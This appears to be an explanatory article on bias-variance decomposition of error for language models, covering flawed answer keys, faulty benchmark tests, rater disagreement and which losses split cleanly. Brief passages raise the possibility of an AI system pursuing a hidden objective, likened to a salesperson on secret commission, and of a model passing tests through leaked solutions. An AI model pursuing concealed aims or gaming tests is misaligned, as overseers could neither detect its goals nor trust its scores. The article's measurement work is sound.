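# Measuring generalisation error when the target is open-ended, unspecified or hidden

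## Target, error, bias and variance

Generalisation error is the average error that a predictive system makes on cases that played no part in building it. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to tell whether a system has learned something that applies to new cases or has only memorised its examples. They often split this error into bias and variance. Bias is the consistent part, which averaging many attempts doesn't remove, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy. Variance is the part that changes from one attempt to the next, as when a scale gives the same person a different reading each time.

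Computing an error requires a target to compare the output with, such as the next day's temperature for a weather forecast or the answer key for a multiple-choice exam. People now give large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, plenty of work without one, such as advice, essays, plans and long projects with a vague brief. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the split between bias and variance to examine a question in AI safety. It examines whether AI models fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal, which would show up as bias, or by behaving inconsistently, which would show up as variance. The paper could measure both only on tasks with a clear target.

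### Error on new cases

A loss is a rule that assigns a number to how wrong an output is, given the target. Squared error, the usual choice when the target is a quantity, is the square of the difference between the output and the target, so a difference of 3 gives a loss of 9. Generalisation error is the expected loss on new cases from the population of interest, meaning the average over all possible cases, weighted by how likely each one is. A data-mining lecture from Carnegie Mellon University uses the term "risk" for the same quantity.

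Nobody can observe all of those cases, so people estimate the error from a sample. Reusing the cases that went into fitting the model usually gives too low an estimate. A toy example in the lecture shows why. A quantity has a true mean of 7 and a variance of 1, and the task is to predict it with a single number, m. The expected squared error on new data is 1 + (m − 7)², where 1 is the variance of the quantity and (m − 7)² is the penalty for predicting a value other than 7.

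Suppose the only three observations available are 7, 8 and 9. The number that fits them best is their mean, 8, with an average squared error of (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. On new data, its expected error is 2. The correct prediction, 7, has a larger error on the three observations, about 1.67, but a smaller expected error on new data, 1. The best-fitting model is selected partly because it happens to match the noise in the observations, and a close chance match is more likely when there are more candidate models.

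Testing on new cases matters even when no model is being fitted. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) imagines a test of 100 true-or-false questions on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, with both models giving the same answers every time. Another equally good set of 100 questions would typically move a score by about 5, so a gap of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better. Rerunning the models on the original questions would not reveal this variation. Wang makes an exception for when only the listed questions matter, as in a driving theory test with a published question bank.

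### Splitting squared error

Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, introduced machine-learning researchers to the split, and the algebra takes only a few lines. Call the target t, a single output y, and the mean of all the outputs m. The miss on one run is t − y. Adding and subtracting m changes nothing:

t − y = (t − m) + (m − y)

Squaring both sides gives three terms:

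(t − y)² = (t − m)² + (m − y)² + 2(t − m)(m − y)

Now average over all the runs. The first term on the right is the same for every run, so it stays as it is. The last term disappears, because t − m is a constant and the average of m − y is zero (m is the mean, so the outputs above it cancel the outputs below it). What remains is

average of (t − y)² = (t − m)² + average of (m − y)²

or, in words, error = bias² + variance.

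In a made-up case, the target is 10 and four runs give 12, 14, 12 and 14. The runs miss by 2, 4, 2 and 4, and the error is the average of the squared misses (4, 16, 4 and 16), which is 10. The mean output is 13, which misses the target by 3, so the squared bias is 9. Each run is 1 away from the mean, so the variance is 1. The squared bias and the variance add up to the error, 10. Averaging many such runs into a single answer could remove the variance, but the squared bias would stay at 9 however many runs were added.

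The mean is the central prediction, the value around which the runs scatter least. Dividing variance by total error gives the variance share, which is 1/10 here. Hägele and colleagues call this ratio error-incoherence.

So far the target has been fixed. Suppose instead that it is 9 half the time and 11 half the time, independently of what the model does. The best possible prediction is 10, which is still off by 1 every time, and this unavoidable error is called noise. Comparing the outputs 12 and 14 with the targets 9 and 11 gives squared errors of 9, 1, 25 and 9, which average 11. With noise included, the full formula is error = noise + bias² + variance, which here is 1 + 9 + 1 = 11.

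Noise is hard to estimate in practice because most datasets record only one answer per question, which doesn't show how much that answer might have varied. In *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) compare the average prediction directly with the recorded labels, so their bias term includes any noise. Hägele and colleagues assume that the noise is zero. Both simplifications are reasonable for a clean dataset, but they count a mistake in the answer key as bias in the model, even if the model was right.

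### From numbers to probabilities

Many tasks call for a choice rather than a quantity, and one choice can't be subtracted from another. Answers to these tasks can instead be written as lists of probabilities. If a question has options A, B and C, and A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0). A model that puts 70% on A and 30% on B gives (0.7, 0.3, 0). The Brier score squares the difference at each position and adds up the results, which here gives 0.09 + 0.09 + 0 = 0.18. As Heskes (2025) explains in *Bias-variance decompositions*, this is the squared distance between the two lists, so the split into bias and variance applies at each position.

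Suppose a second run of the same model gives (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), which scores 0.49 + 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.74. The average of the two scores is 0.46. The mean of the two lists is (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), and its squared distance from the target is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Each run lies at a squared distance of 0.08 from that mean. These two squared distances again add up to the average score, 0.38 + 0.08 = 0.46.

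The method also works when a model only names an option, because "B" becomes (0, 1, 0). If the correct answer is A and a model answers A seven times in ten and B the other three, its mean is (0.7, 0.3, 0). Its squared bias is 0.18 and its variance is 0.42, so 70% of its error is variance. A model that always answers B has a squared bias of 2 and no variance. Some other losses split as neatly as squared error, but the most obvious loss, a count of wrong answers, does not.

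### What the average runs over

All of these formulas average over "runs", a word that has been used for two different things. For Geman and colleagues, each run is a newly trained model. They imagine drawing a new training set of the same size, fitting again, and asking how much the prediction at one particular input would change. Yang and colleagues did roughly this with image classifiers. They split 50,000 training images into two random halves, trained a network on each half, and measured how much the two networks disagreed, repeating this for three random splits. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) also includes randomness in the optimisation, which can produce different networks from identical data.

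Retraining a large language model dozens of times would be very expensive. Hägele and colleagues instead keep one finished model fixed and ask it the same question repeatedly, at least 30 times in most of their experiments. They vary the random sampling of the answer on all tasks, and the worked examples in the prompt on some. A fixed model can give varying answers because it produces a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software then draws from those probabilities. Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, point out that even with the randomness setting at zero, parallel processing on the hardware can still change the output.

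The same error can count as variance across training runs but as bias across repeated prompts to one model. Suppose the target is 10 and a training recipe is equally likely to produce a model that always answers 12 or one that always answers 8. Averaged over retraining, the mean answer is 10, the squared bias is 0 and the variance is 4. If the first model is prompted a hundred times, it answers 12 every time, so the squared bias is 4 and the variance is 0. Someone choosing a training method needs the retraining figures, while someone using a single deployed model needs the figures from repeated prompting. Low variance across repeated prompts is not evidence about what a second training run would have produced.

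Varying the prompt measures variance only if the task stays the same. "What is the capital of Australia?" and "Name Australia's capital city" are the same task in different words, so if the answers differ, that is variance. "What is Australia's largest city?" is a different task and should get a different answer. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) therefore requires prompt variants to keep the task or rubric, the inserted test content, the answer format, the level of reasoning and the scoring method constant.

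*Brittlebench* (2026) divides the variation in a model's scores into three components: how hard the questions are, how the prompt is worded, and what changes from run to run when question and wording stay the same. Only the wording and run-to-run components belong in the variance of a fixed model on a given task. Question difficulty is excluded because a model that always passes the easy questions and always fails the hard ones gets the same result on each question every time, even though its scores vary a great deal across the test.

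### Variance without a target

Look again at the two terms on the right-hand side of the split. The target t appears in (t − m)², the squared bias. It does not appear in the average of (m − y)², the variance, which needs only the outputs and their own mean. So the four runs of 12, 14, 12 and 14 have the same variance whatever the right answer turns out to be:

| Target | Bias² | Variance | Error | Variance share |
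|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 20 | 49 | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| unknown | unknown | 1 | at least 1 | unknown |

The bottom row describes someone who has the outputs but no target. Squared error can never be smaller than the variance, so widely scattered answers guarantee some error. But they can't put an upper limit on the error, because tightly clustered answers might all be right or all be wrong in the same way. They can't calculate the variance share either, since its denominator is the total error. Yang and colleagues find the bias by subtracting variance from error, but computing that error requires a target.

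Haase and colleagues measured variance in a task with no correct answer. They asked 12 language models for uses for a plastic bottle, with 10 versions of the prompt and 100 runs of each combination. The choice of model accounted for 51% of the variation in the number of ideas per response, rerunning the same model on the same prompt for 34%, and the prompt for only 4%. For the originality of the ideas, as scored by an automated system, the prompt accounted for 36% and rerunning for about 11%. The variation between reruns makes it risky to judge a prompt by a single response. The experiment could not measure bias because there was no correct number of ideas or level of originality to compare the responses with.

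### Open-ended, unspecified and hidden targets

A target can be missing for different reasons, and the remedy depends on the reason.

A task is open-ended when many outputs would be acceptable. For example, a visitor might ask a friend where to have dinner when twenty restaurants in the neighbourhood would be good choices. If only one of them is set as the target, the other nineteen count as errors. If the friend suggests a different one of the twenty each time, the suggestions have high variance even though all of them are acceptable.

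In an unspecified task, nobody has written down what they want. For example, someone might ask a helper to tidy the garage without saying what can be thrown away. The task need not be open-ended, since the owner may be happy with only one outcome. But two people scoring the result could apply different standards, and the owner may not realise they wanted to keep the old bicycle until it is gone.

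A hidden target exists, but the measurer can't see it. Sometimes the truth is unknown. When guests at a fair guess the number of sweets in a sealed jar, anyone can measure the spread of their guesses, but nobody can measure the bias until someone opens the jar and counts. In other cases the system's own aim is hidden. A shop assistant on a secret commission recommends the same phone to everybody. A customer who knows which phone would suit them can work out how far off the advice is, but can't tell from that what the assistant is after. To test for the commission, the customer would have to suspect it and then compare the recommendations with what the commission pays for. The advice might have almost no bias when measured against that target.

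These difficulties can overlap. A request for "a good strategy for the company" may have many acceptable answers and no written standard, and the chosen strategy's results may stay unknown for years.

Hägele and colleagues write that the need for well-defined targets "limits what we can confidently measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives". Splitting error into bias and variance requires both an average output and a distance from the truth, so they relied on multiple-choice answers, software tests and mathematical objectives. When they removed the answer options from a set of safety questions, they converted the free-text replies into vectors, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. They reported the variance of those vectors but no bias. On unspecified targets they had to rely on judgement, and they believe that the objectives in their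 tasks did not differ meaningfully from the intended ones.

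## Choosing a target and checking it

Anyone who wants to measure bias must first decide what counts as right. An exam question may come with its answer, but for most paid work somebody has to build the target. The target is usually an answer key, a set of tests, a rubric, a written specification or a finished piece of professional work.

### Forms of target

The simplest target is an answer key. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from physicists and gave them to five AI agents, which are language models with tools such as web search and code execution. A program can compare an answer with a key instantly and in the same way every time, which makes repeated runs practical. But using a key limits which questions can be asked. Physicists often give a result as a formula, and one formula can take many equivalent forms, so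 Chandra and colleagues added specific values to such questions to get numerical answers. They also point out that a concrete calculation comes late in physics research, after someone has chosen a theory and a question worth asking about it. A key can't be used to check those earlier choices.

For software, the usual target is a set of unit tests, small programs that run a piece of code and check what it does. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 500 real problems from open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that a solution has to pass some tests that failed before the fix and others that already passed, which guard against breaking something else. Tests can accept any program that behaves correctly, however it is written, but they check only the behaviour they run, so they don't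 measure whether anyone else could read the code. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the maintainers of these projects, who decide which changes go in, would reject roughly half of the AI-written solutions that passed. Unlike human contributors, the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback.

A rubric is a list of criteria written by someone who knows the work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding benchmark from Cognition, for which maintainers wrote down what they would require before merging a change into their own projects. A solution that fails any of the criteria marked as blockers scores zero. The other criteria, such as readability, add to the score only if the solution passes every blocker. Tests cover behaviour, and a language model checks style against the maintainer's instructions. According to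 Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, that version also combines a maintainer's rubric with held-out tests, which the agent can't see while working. Cognition released version 2.0 in October 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result in a comparison that its developer, Anthropic, published in November.

Rubrics capture standards that tests miss, but they take a lot of work. Each FrontierCode task took a maintainer more than 40 hours. Rubrics also depend on one person's judgement about which problems are blockers and which are merely untidy.

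A written specification sets out in advance what the output should do. One FrontierCode task is to add a function, LOG_WARNING, that prints a program's warnings, and to use it "in every instance" of a warning message. The instructions also specify where the warnings should appear and what word they should start with. Claude Opus 4.8, an earlier Anthropic model, used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The text on the screen was the same, but the solution failed a blocker because the lines could end up in different places if somebody later changed the function. A specification has the advantage that the worker sees it too, but someone still has to interpret it, and people could disagree about whether the second line of a warning is a new "instance".

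The fifth option is to compare the output with a professional's work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses 240 freelance projects, including architecture, animation and data analysis, each with its brief and a professional's finished work. Evaluators compare an AI system's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. The team first tried a detailed rubric for each project, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards.

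The professional's work sets the standard of quality, but a completely different design can still meet it. That standard depends on how good the particular freelancer was. Evaluation also has to be quick compared with the work. On average, the projects took people 28.9 hours and each judgement took evaluators 11.4 minutes.

In October 2025 the best agent met the standard on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. Some of the rise came from the set-up, because in the July round a second agent reviewed each draft as a demanding client might and sent it back for changes. Results also depend on which professional standard is used. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research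 organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

### Wrong keys and faulty tests

The best agent in *TheoPhysEval*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 49 of the 50 problems. Its first score was lower because Chandra and colleagues initially thought it had made mistakes on several more. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found that the agent was right in every case and that the experts' own solutions contained subtle errors.

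Two of the questions had a different fault. They did not specify a convention, so more than one number could be correct. The answer key now allows for the conventions the agents used, but a later model that makes another legitimate choice could still be marked wrong.

Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found similar faults on a much larger scale. They asked physicists to review questions from six physics benchmarks and identify the source of each error. The physicists attributed 194 of the 308 errors to a defective question or reference answer, 95 to a grader that failed to recognise a correct answer, and 19 to the model. In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the grading software gave no credit because it did not recognise this as equivalent to the reference answer, √6P/18. Another question, about the energy of a magnetic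 system, did not specify which of two standard conventions to use, and the two give energies that differ by a factor of four.

The corrections made a large difference to scores. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult questions written by experts, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% before the corrections and 78.7% after. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the second covers only the 116 questions left after the team removed 86 faulty ones.

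Tests go wrong too. OpenAI audited 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

| Fault | Share of the 138 tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require a particular way of writing the solution | 35.5% | 49 |
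| Tests check for features the task didn't mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 |

In one task, the tests import a function called get_annotation, which the problem description never mentions. A solution that does the same job under another name fails before its behaviour is tested. In another task, the description covers one bug, but the tests come from a change that fixed three.

Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark, so at least that share is faulty, even if every task that OpenAI didn't audit is sound. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left about 95 tasks unsolved, so faulty tasks could have accounted for many of those failures. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, so faulty tasks don't always cause failures. In one of them, its written reasoning showed that it knew about a parameter from the software's release history. The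 tests required that parameter, but the task didn't mention it.

Because this audit started from failures, it was better suited to finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too lenient. A later audit, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, looked for both in SWE-bench Pro, a successor with 731 public tasks. Software engineers judged 249 of these tasks to be broken, while a review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200. The two reviews differed most on tests that let an incomplete fix pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the label the engineers chose most often, compared with 4.1% in the agent review.

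OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its advice to use the benchmark. The top pass rate had already reached 80.3%. With only about 20% of tasks unsolved, the leading model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. The tests may have been lenient, or the model may have guessed an unstated requirement or seen the published solution.

### What a wrong key does to the split

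A mistake in the answer key counts as bias in the model, so a few wrong keys can change what kind of error the model appears to make.

Suppose a test has 1,000 true-or-false questions, and the answer key is wrong on 20 of them. A model answers every question correctly except in a random 1% of its runs. The Brier score is 0 when an answer matches the key and 2 when it doesn't.

On a question whose answer key is correct, the target is (1, 0) and the model's mean answer is (0.99, 0.01). The squared bias is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002 and the variance is 0.0198, for a total error of 0.02. Almost all of this is variance, as expected for a model whose only errors are occasional slips.

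On a question with a wrong key, the target is (0, 1). The model behaves exactly as before, so its variance is still 0.0198, but its squared bias is now 0.99² + 0.99² = 1.9602. Over the whole test:

squared bias = 980 × 0.0002 + 20 × 1.9602 = 39.4

variance = 1,000 × 0.0198 = 19.8

The total error is 59.2. Squared bias from the 20 wrong keys accounts for 39.2 of that, or about two thirds. With a correct key, the total error would have been 20, 99% of it variance.

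The distortion grows as the model improves:

| Model slips in | Variance share with a correct key | Variance share with 20 wrong keys | Share of measured error that is bias from the wrong keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of runs | 90% | 78% | 14% |
| 1% of runs | 99% | 33% | 66% |
| 0.1% of runs | 99.9% | 5% | 95% |

All three models make only random errors. But the wrong keys add roughly the same squared bias for each model, while the real errors shrink as the models improve, so the best model appears to fail almost entirely by consistently giving wrong answers. Someone comparing a weak model with a strong one could mistake this for a change in how models fail.

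Faulty tests have the same effect. In their coding experiment, Hägele and colleagues recorded which tests each solution passed as a list of ones and zeros, and compared it with a list of all ones. If a test requires a function name that the task never mentions, and the model never guesses it, that position is zero in every run, which adds bias but no variance.

Wrong keys can also hide bias. If the model and the person who wrote the key share a misconception, the model gives the same wrong answer as the key every time, and its measured error is zero. This is a particular risk when people use AI to prepare the key. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that some of their experts used AI tools to help solve the problems. A mistake that an expert and an agent both took from the same tool would not have shown up as a disagreement, so it would not have sent the team back to the experts.

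### When competent people disagree

So far each question has had one right answer, even where the key was wrong. Suppose instead that 60% of competent raters would choose A and 40% would choose B, and that the target is the choice of one rater picked at random. The disagreement then counts as noise. Without information about which rater will be picked, the best possible prediction is (0.6, 0.4). Its loss is 0.32 when the rater chooses A and 0.72 when the rater chooses B, which averages 0.48.

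Three models that treat the question differently get these scores:

| Output | Noise | Bias² | Variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0 | 0.80 |
| States 60% A and 40% B every time | 0.48 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Answers A in 60% of runs and B in 40% | 0.48 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The third model imitates the raters perfectly and has no bias, but it scores worst because its random choices often differ from the rater's.

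Benchmark builders commonly record only the majority answer. With A as the key, the model that always answers A has no error, while the one that states 60/40 scores 0.32, all of which appears as bias. A is the right target if people want the majority's answer, but if they want to know how opinion divides, the key penalises the only model that reports the division.

Two independent ratings per question are enough to estimate the average noise across a test, and with it the lowest achievable Brier score. This works because 0.48 is also the chance that two randomly chosen raters disagree, since the first can choose A and the second B (0.6 × 0.4) or the other way round (0.4 × 0.6). The same holds for any number of options.

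On average, vote shares from a small panel underestimate how often two raters disagree. If five raters split three to two, the shares give a disagreement rate of 0.48, but 6 of the 10 possible pairs disagree, a rate of 0.60. Counting pairs is correct on average because it never compares a rater with themselves.

We can use this estimate to separate noise from bias even when the key records one rater's choice per question. Over many questions like the one above, a model that always gives the majority answer would have an average squared distance of 0.80 from the recorded answers. Subtracting the noise of 0.48 leaves its squared bias, 0.32.

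High agreement between evaluators can mislead when nearly every item gets the same verdict. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement on whether an AI system's work was acceptable, but the best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. Two evaluators who each accepted a random 2.5% would agree about 95% of the time. If they each accepted a random 41%, they would agree only about 52% of the time, so 94.4% agreement would be much better evidence that the judgements were reliable. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI systems' work becomes more complex, and suggest countering this with more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations.

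Raters sometimes disagree because a question has no single answer, and sometimes because they misread something or get tired. Majority voting removes most of these mistakes. If each of three raters independently errs 5% of the time on a clear question, the majority is wrong about 0.7% of the time. Voting helps little when opinion is really divided. If 60% of raters favour A and 40% favour B, a panel of three would choose A about 65% of the time, so the answer key would depend heavily on who was on the panel.

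One way to tell these cases apart is to let the raters read each other's reasons and then rate again. Someone who overlooked a line in the question will usually change their answer. If the raters made different assumptions, the question needs a clarifying sentence, as with the magnetic system whose energy depended on an unstated convention. If they understand the question the same way and still disagree, the target should reflect their disagreement. Raters can also change their answers because a colleague is persuasive or senior, so it's worth keeping the original ratings.

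A rating form that forces a choice can make raters seem to disagree about what is acceptable when they don't. Suppose ten editors must choose between two headlines, and six choose A. All ten might be happy to print either, with six slightly preferring A. Or six might think B is misleading and four think A is. The votes are the same, but in the first case neither headline is an error, while in the second some editors would reject whichever one the model wrote. Asking the editors to mark every headline they would accept distinguishes the two cases.

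Noise also depends on what information the model has. If 60% of raters want "colour" and 40% want "color", a model with no information about the reader can't avoid the noise. But if each rater's preference is determined by their country, giving the model the reader's location removes the noise entirely.

### A procedure for checking a target

The first step is to have competent people solve a random sample of the tasks again, without seeing the key. Lu and colleagues do a version of this, in which researchers solve a random subset of tasks to check that the instructions are clear and the grading is fair. A random sample gives an unbiased estimate of how many keys are wrong, but it is a slow way to find them. In the test with 20 wrong keys among 1,000 questions, a sample of 100 would contain two on average, and none about 12% of the time. Even if a sample of 100 contains no wrong keys, that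 result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%.

To find individual faults, it's more efficient to run a strong model repeatedly and check the questions where its answer consistently differs from the key. In the same example, the model would be marked wrong on almost every run for the 20 questions with wrong keys, and on about one run in a hundred for the others. A reviewer who started with the questions most consistently marked wrong would find all 20 almost immediately. If the model also outputs its confidence, confident answers that are consistently marked wrong should come first.

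Ansari and colleagues used this approach on four of their six benchmarks, reviewing only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had apparently failed on every attempt. Humanity's Last Exam had 98 such questions. The reviewers attributed 86 of these failures to the question or its reference answer, 4 to the grading and 8 to the model.

Some consistent errors are the model's mistakes rather than faults in the answer key, so a person has to examine each one before changing the key. One question asked for the sum of three factors in a physics calculation. In all four attempts, the model correctly found the factors to be 48, 16 and 128 but reported 1/48 + 1/16 + 1/128 instead of their sum. This is bias in the ordinary sense, and removing the question would have hidden it.

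Checking only failures biases the score upward, because it corrects the faults that lowered the score and leaves those that raised it. The reviewer should also check some successes. For FrontierCode, each task's author tries to get a bad solution past the grading, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and if that solution fails, the rubric is too rigid. After any correction, every model needs rescoring, including those whose answers didn't prompt the review.

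Repairing a faulty question, where possible, is better than deleting it. Ansari and colleagues deleted 43% of the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which may have changed the mix of topics and difficulty. In a condensed-matter physics benchmark, they repaired 29 of the 50 questions and dropped only one. Repairs involve judgement, so publishing the old and new wording lets others check that a question hasn't become easier.

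The last step is to measure agreement. At least two people should rate the same items without conferring, and the results should include how often they disagreed as well as how often each verdict occurred. For a task with a fixed answer, disagreement shows which questions need to be checked again. Any disagreement that remains after that check is noise, and it sets the lowest Brier score a model can reach against those raters, however capable the model is.

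## Choosing a loss that splits into bias and variance

Once the target is settled, the measurer chooses a loss, which affects how much of a model's error appears as bias and how much as variance. Suppose a job takes 10 hours, and a model estimates 5 hours in half of its runs and 20 hours in the other half. Under squared error, the mean estimate is 12.5 hours, so the squared bias is 6.25 and the variance is 56.25, which is 90% of the error. But for some purposes, half the true time and twice the true time are equally bad estimates, and squared error on the logarithms of the times penalises them equally. The mean of the logarithms then corresponds to 10 hours, so the bias is zero and all of the error is variance.

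Both of these losses split into parts that add up to the total, but many losses don't.

### What makes a split clean

Heskes sets out what a "clean" split requires. Write L(t, y) for the loss when the target is t and the output is y. The split uses two centres. The central target, s, is the single prediction with the lowest average loss against the targets. The central prediction, m, is the value that would give the outputs the lowest average loss if it were the target. A loss splits cleanly if, whatever the targets and outputs,

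average of L(t, y) = average of L(t, s) + L(s, m) + average of L(m, y)

or, in words, expected loss = noise + bias + variance. For squared error, both centres are means and L(s, m) is the squared bias.

Noise depends only on the targets, and variance only on the outputs. Bias depends only on the centre of the targets and the centre of the outputs. Without these conditions the parts would be hard to interpret. If variance depended on the targets, for example, correcting a mistake in the answer key could change a model's variance even though its outputs stayed the same.

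### Bregman divergences

The losses that split cleanly belong to a family called Bregman divergences, or are close relatives of them. Each one comes from a curve that bends upwards everywhere, such as A(x) = x². To find the loss, draw the tangent to the curve at the output y, follow it to the target t, and measure how far the curve lies above it there:

D(t, y) = A(t) − A(y) − A′(y) × (t − y)

Here A′(y) is the slope of the curve at y. In the earlier example, the target is 10 and the output is 13. At 13 the curve x² has a height of 169 and a slope of 26, so the tangent's height at 10 is 169 − 3 × 26 = 91. The curve's height at 10 is 100, so the gap is 9, which is the squared error.

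Another choice of curve, the sum of p × log p over the options, gives the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two lists of probabilities. The loss is the sum of t × log(t/y), where t is the target's probability for an option and y is the model's. When the target puts 100% on the right option, the loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave that option. The loss is 0.11 if the model gave it 90%, 0.69 if it gave 50%, and 4.61 if it gave 1%.

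Pfau (2025), in *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences*, gives a short proof that every loss in the family splits into noise, bias and variance. He first posted it in 2013, and notes that the result was already known. The main idea is that when the formula is multiplied out, the target t and the output y appear together only in the product t × A′(y). Every other term depends on t alone or y alone. So when we average over many outputs, the target is multiplied only by the average of their slopes A′(y).

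Let m be the point where the slope equals that average. The average loss of the outputs exceeds the loss of m by the same amount for every target. When the target is m, the loss of m is zero, so this amount is the average of D(m, y), which is the variance.

By the same argument, the centre is found by averaging slopes. For x², the slope at y is 2y, so the centre is the ordinary mean. For KL divergence, the slope depends on the logarithm of each probability, so the centre comes from averaging logarithms, which gives a geometric mean, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

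The squared difference of logarithms in the hours example is a g-Bregman divergence, which is slightly more general than a Bregman divergence. It applies the same reversible transformation, g, to the target and the output, then takes a Bregman divergence between the results. Heskes proves that among continuous losses that are never negative, and are zero only when the output equals the target, only g-Bregman divergences have a clean split. The converse needs some conditions, because certain g-Bregman divergences stop splitting cleanly when the outputs are probabilities that must add up to 1, although squared error and KL divergence still split.

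The theorem's practical drawback is that losses in this family are sensitive to outliers. Suppose the target is 10, nine runs answer 10, and a tenth answers 110. The mean is 20, so the squared bias is 100 and the variance is 900. The outlier produces all of the error, including the bias, even though the model is exactly right nine times out of ten. The median is still 10, but the median minimises absolute error, which does not split cleanly into bias and variance.

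### Why absolute error and counts of wrong answers fail

Absolute error is the distance between output and target. For the four runs from earlier, 12, 14, 12 and 14, the average absolute error is 1 whether the target is 12, 13 or 14. If this error split cleanly into bias and variance, the variance would be the same for all three targets, so the bias would have to be the same too. No central prediction is equally far from 12, 13 and 14, so absolute error does not split cleanly.

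Zero-one loss counts 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of runs and B in 40%. The error rate is 0.4 if A is right and 0.6 if B is right. The central prediction has to be either A or B, so the bias is 0 if that answer is right and 1 if the other is. If the error rate were bias plus variance, with the same variance in both cases, the two error rates would differ by 1 rather than 0.2.

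Heskes gives a general reason why absolute error and zero-one loss don't split cleanly into bias and variance. Both are symmetric, meaning that swapping the output and the target doesn't change the loss, and the only symmetric loss with a clean split is squared distance, possibly after a transformation. The squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, which is more than the total of 1 + 1 = 2 for going from 0 to 1 and then from 1 to 2. With absolute error or zero-one loss, going through an intermediate point never gives a smaller total than going directly.

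Bias and variance can still bound the error in these cases. In *A Unified Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Domingos defines them for any loss by using a central prediction, which is the mean for squared error, the median for absolute error and the most common answer for zero-one loss. He shows that if the loss behaves like an ordinary distance and the target has no noise, the error lies between the difference of bias and variance and their sum. For example, if the target is 13 and the runs give 12, 14 and 14, the median is 14, the bias is 1 and the variance is 0.67. The average absolute error is 1, which lies between the bounds of 0.33 and 1.67.

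### Three splits for multiple-choice answers

Researchers use three splits for multiple-choice questions. All three appear in the work of Hägele and colleagues, who assume that there is no noise.

For zero-one loss, Domingos gets an exact formula by adding a factor, c, in front of the variance:

error rate = bias + c × variance

The bias is 0 if the most common answer is right and 1 if it is wrong. The variance is the share of runs that give some other answer. If the most common answer is right, those runs are all wrong, so c, the multiplier on the variance, is 1. If the most common answer is wrong and there are only two options, those runs are all right, so c is −1 and variance reduces the error.

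With more than two options, a departure from a wrong answer can also be wrong, so the factor is minus the fraction of departures that are right. Suppose A is right and 30 runs give B 18 times, A 6 times and C 6 times. The bias is 1, the variance is 0.4 and half of the departures are right, so the error rate is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. Hägele and colleagues write the factor as either 1 or −1, which is not exact for a question like this. But they don't use it to calculate a variance share, because under zero-one loss the averages of bias and variance over many questions don't add up to the average error.

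The Brier score splits into bias and variance without the sign factor that the error rate needs. This holds even when a model only names an option, in which case each wrong answer scores 2 and the average score is exactly twice the error rate. The Brier score avoids the sign factor because it allows a central prediction such as (0.6, 0.4), which is not an answer the model could have named.

Halving the Brier terms therefore gives a decomposition of the error rate. Kohavi and Wolpert (1996) proposed a split of this kind in *Bias Plus Variance Decomposition for Zero-One Loss Functions*, partly because an earlier one could produce a negative variance. Domingos objects that their split can assign bias to a classifier that always makes the best possible choice. This happened in the earlier example where 60% of raters preferred A. The model that always answered A had a squared bias of 0.32, though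 no other choice would have matched a random rater more often. The objection matters only if the task is to pick an answer rather than to report how opinion divides.

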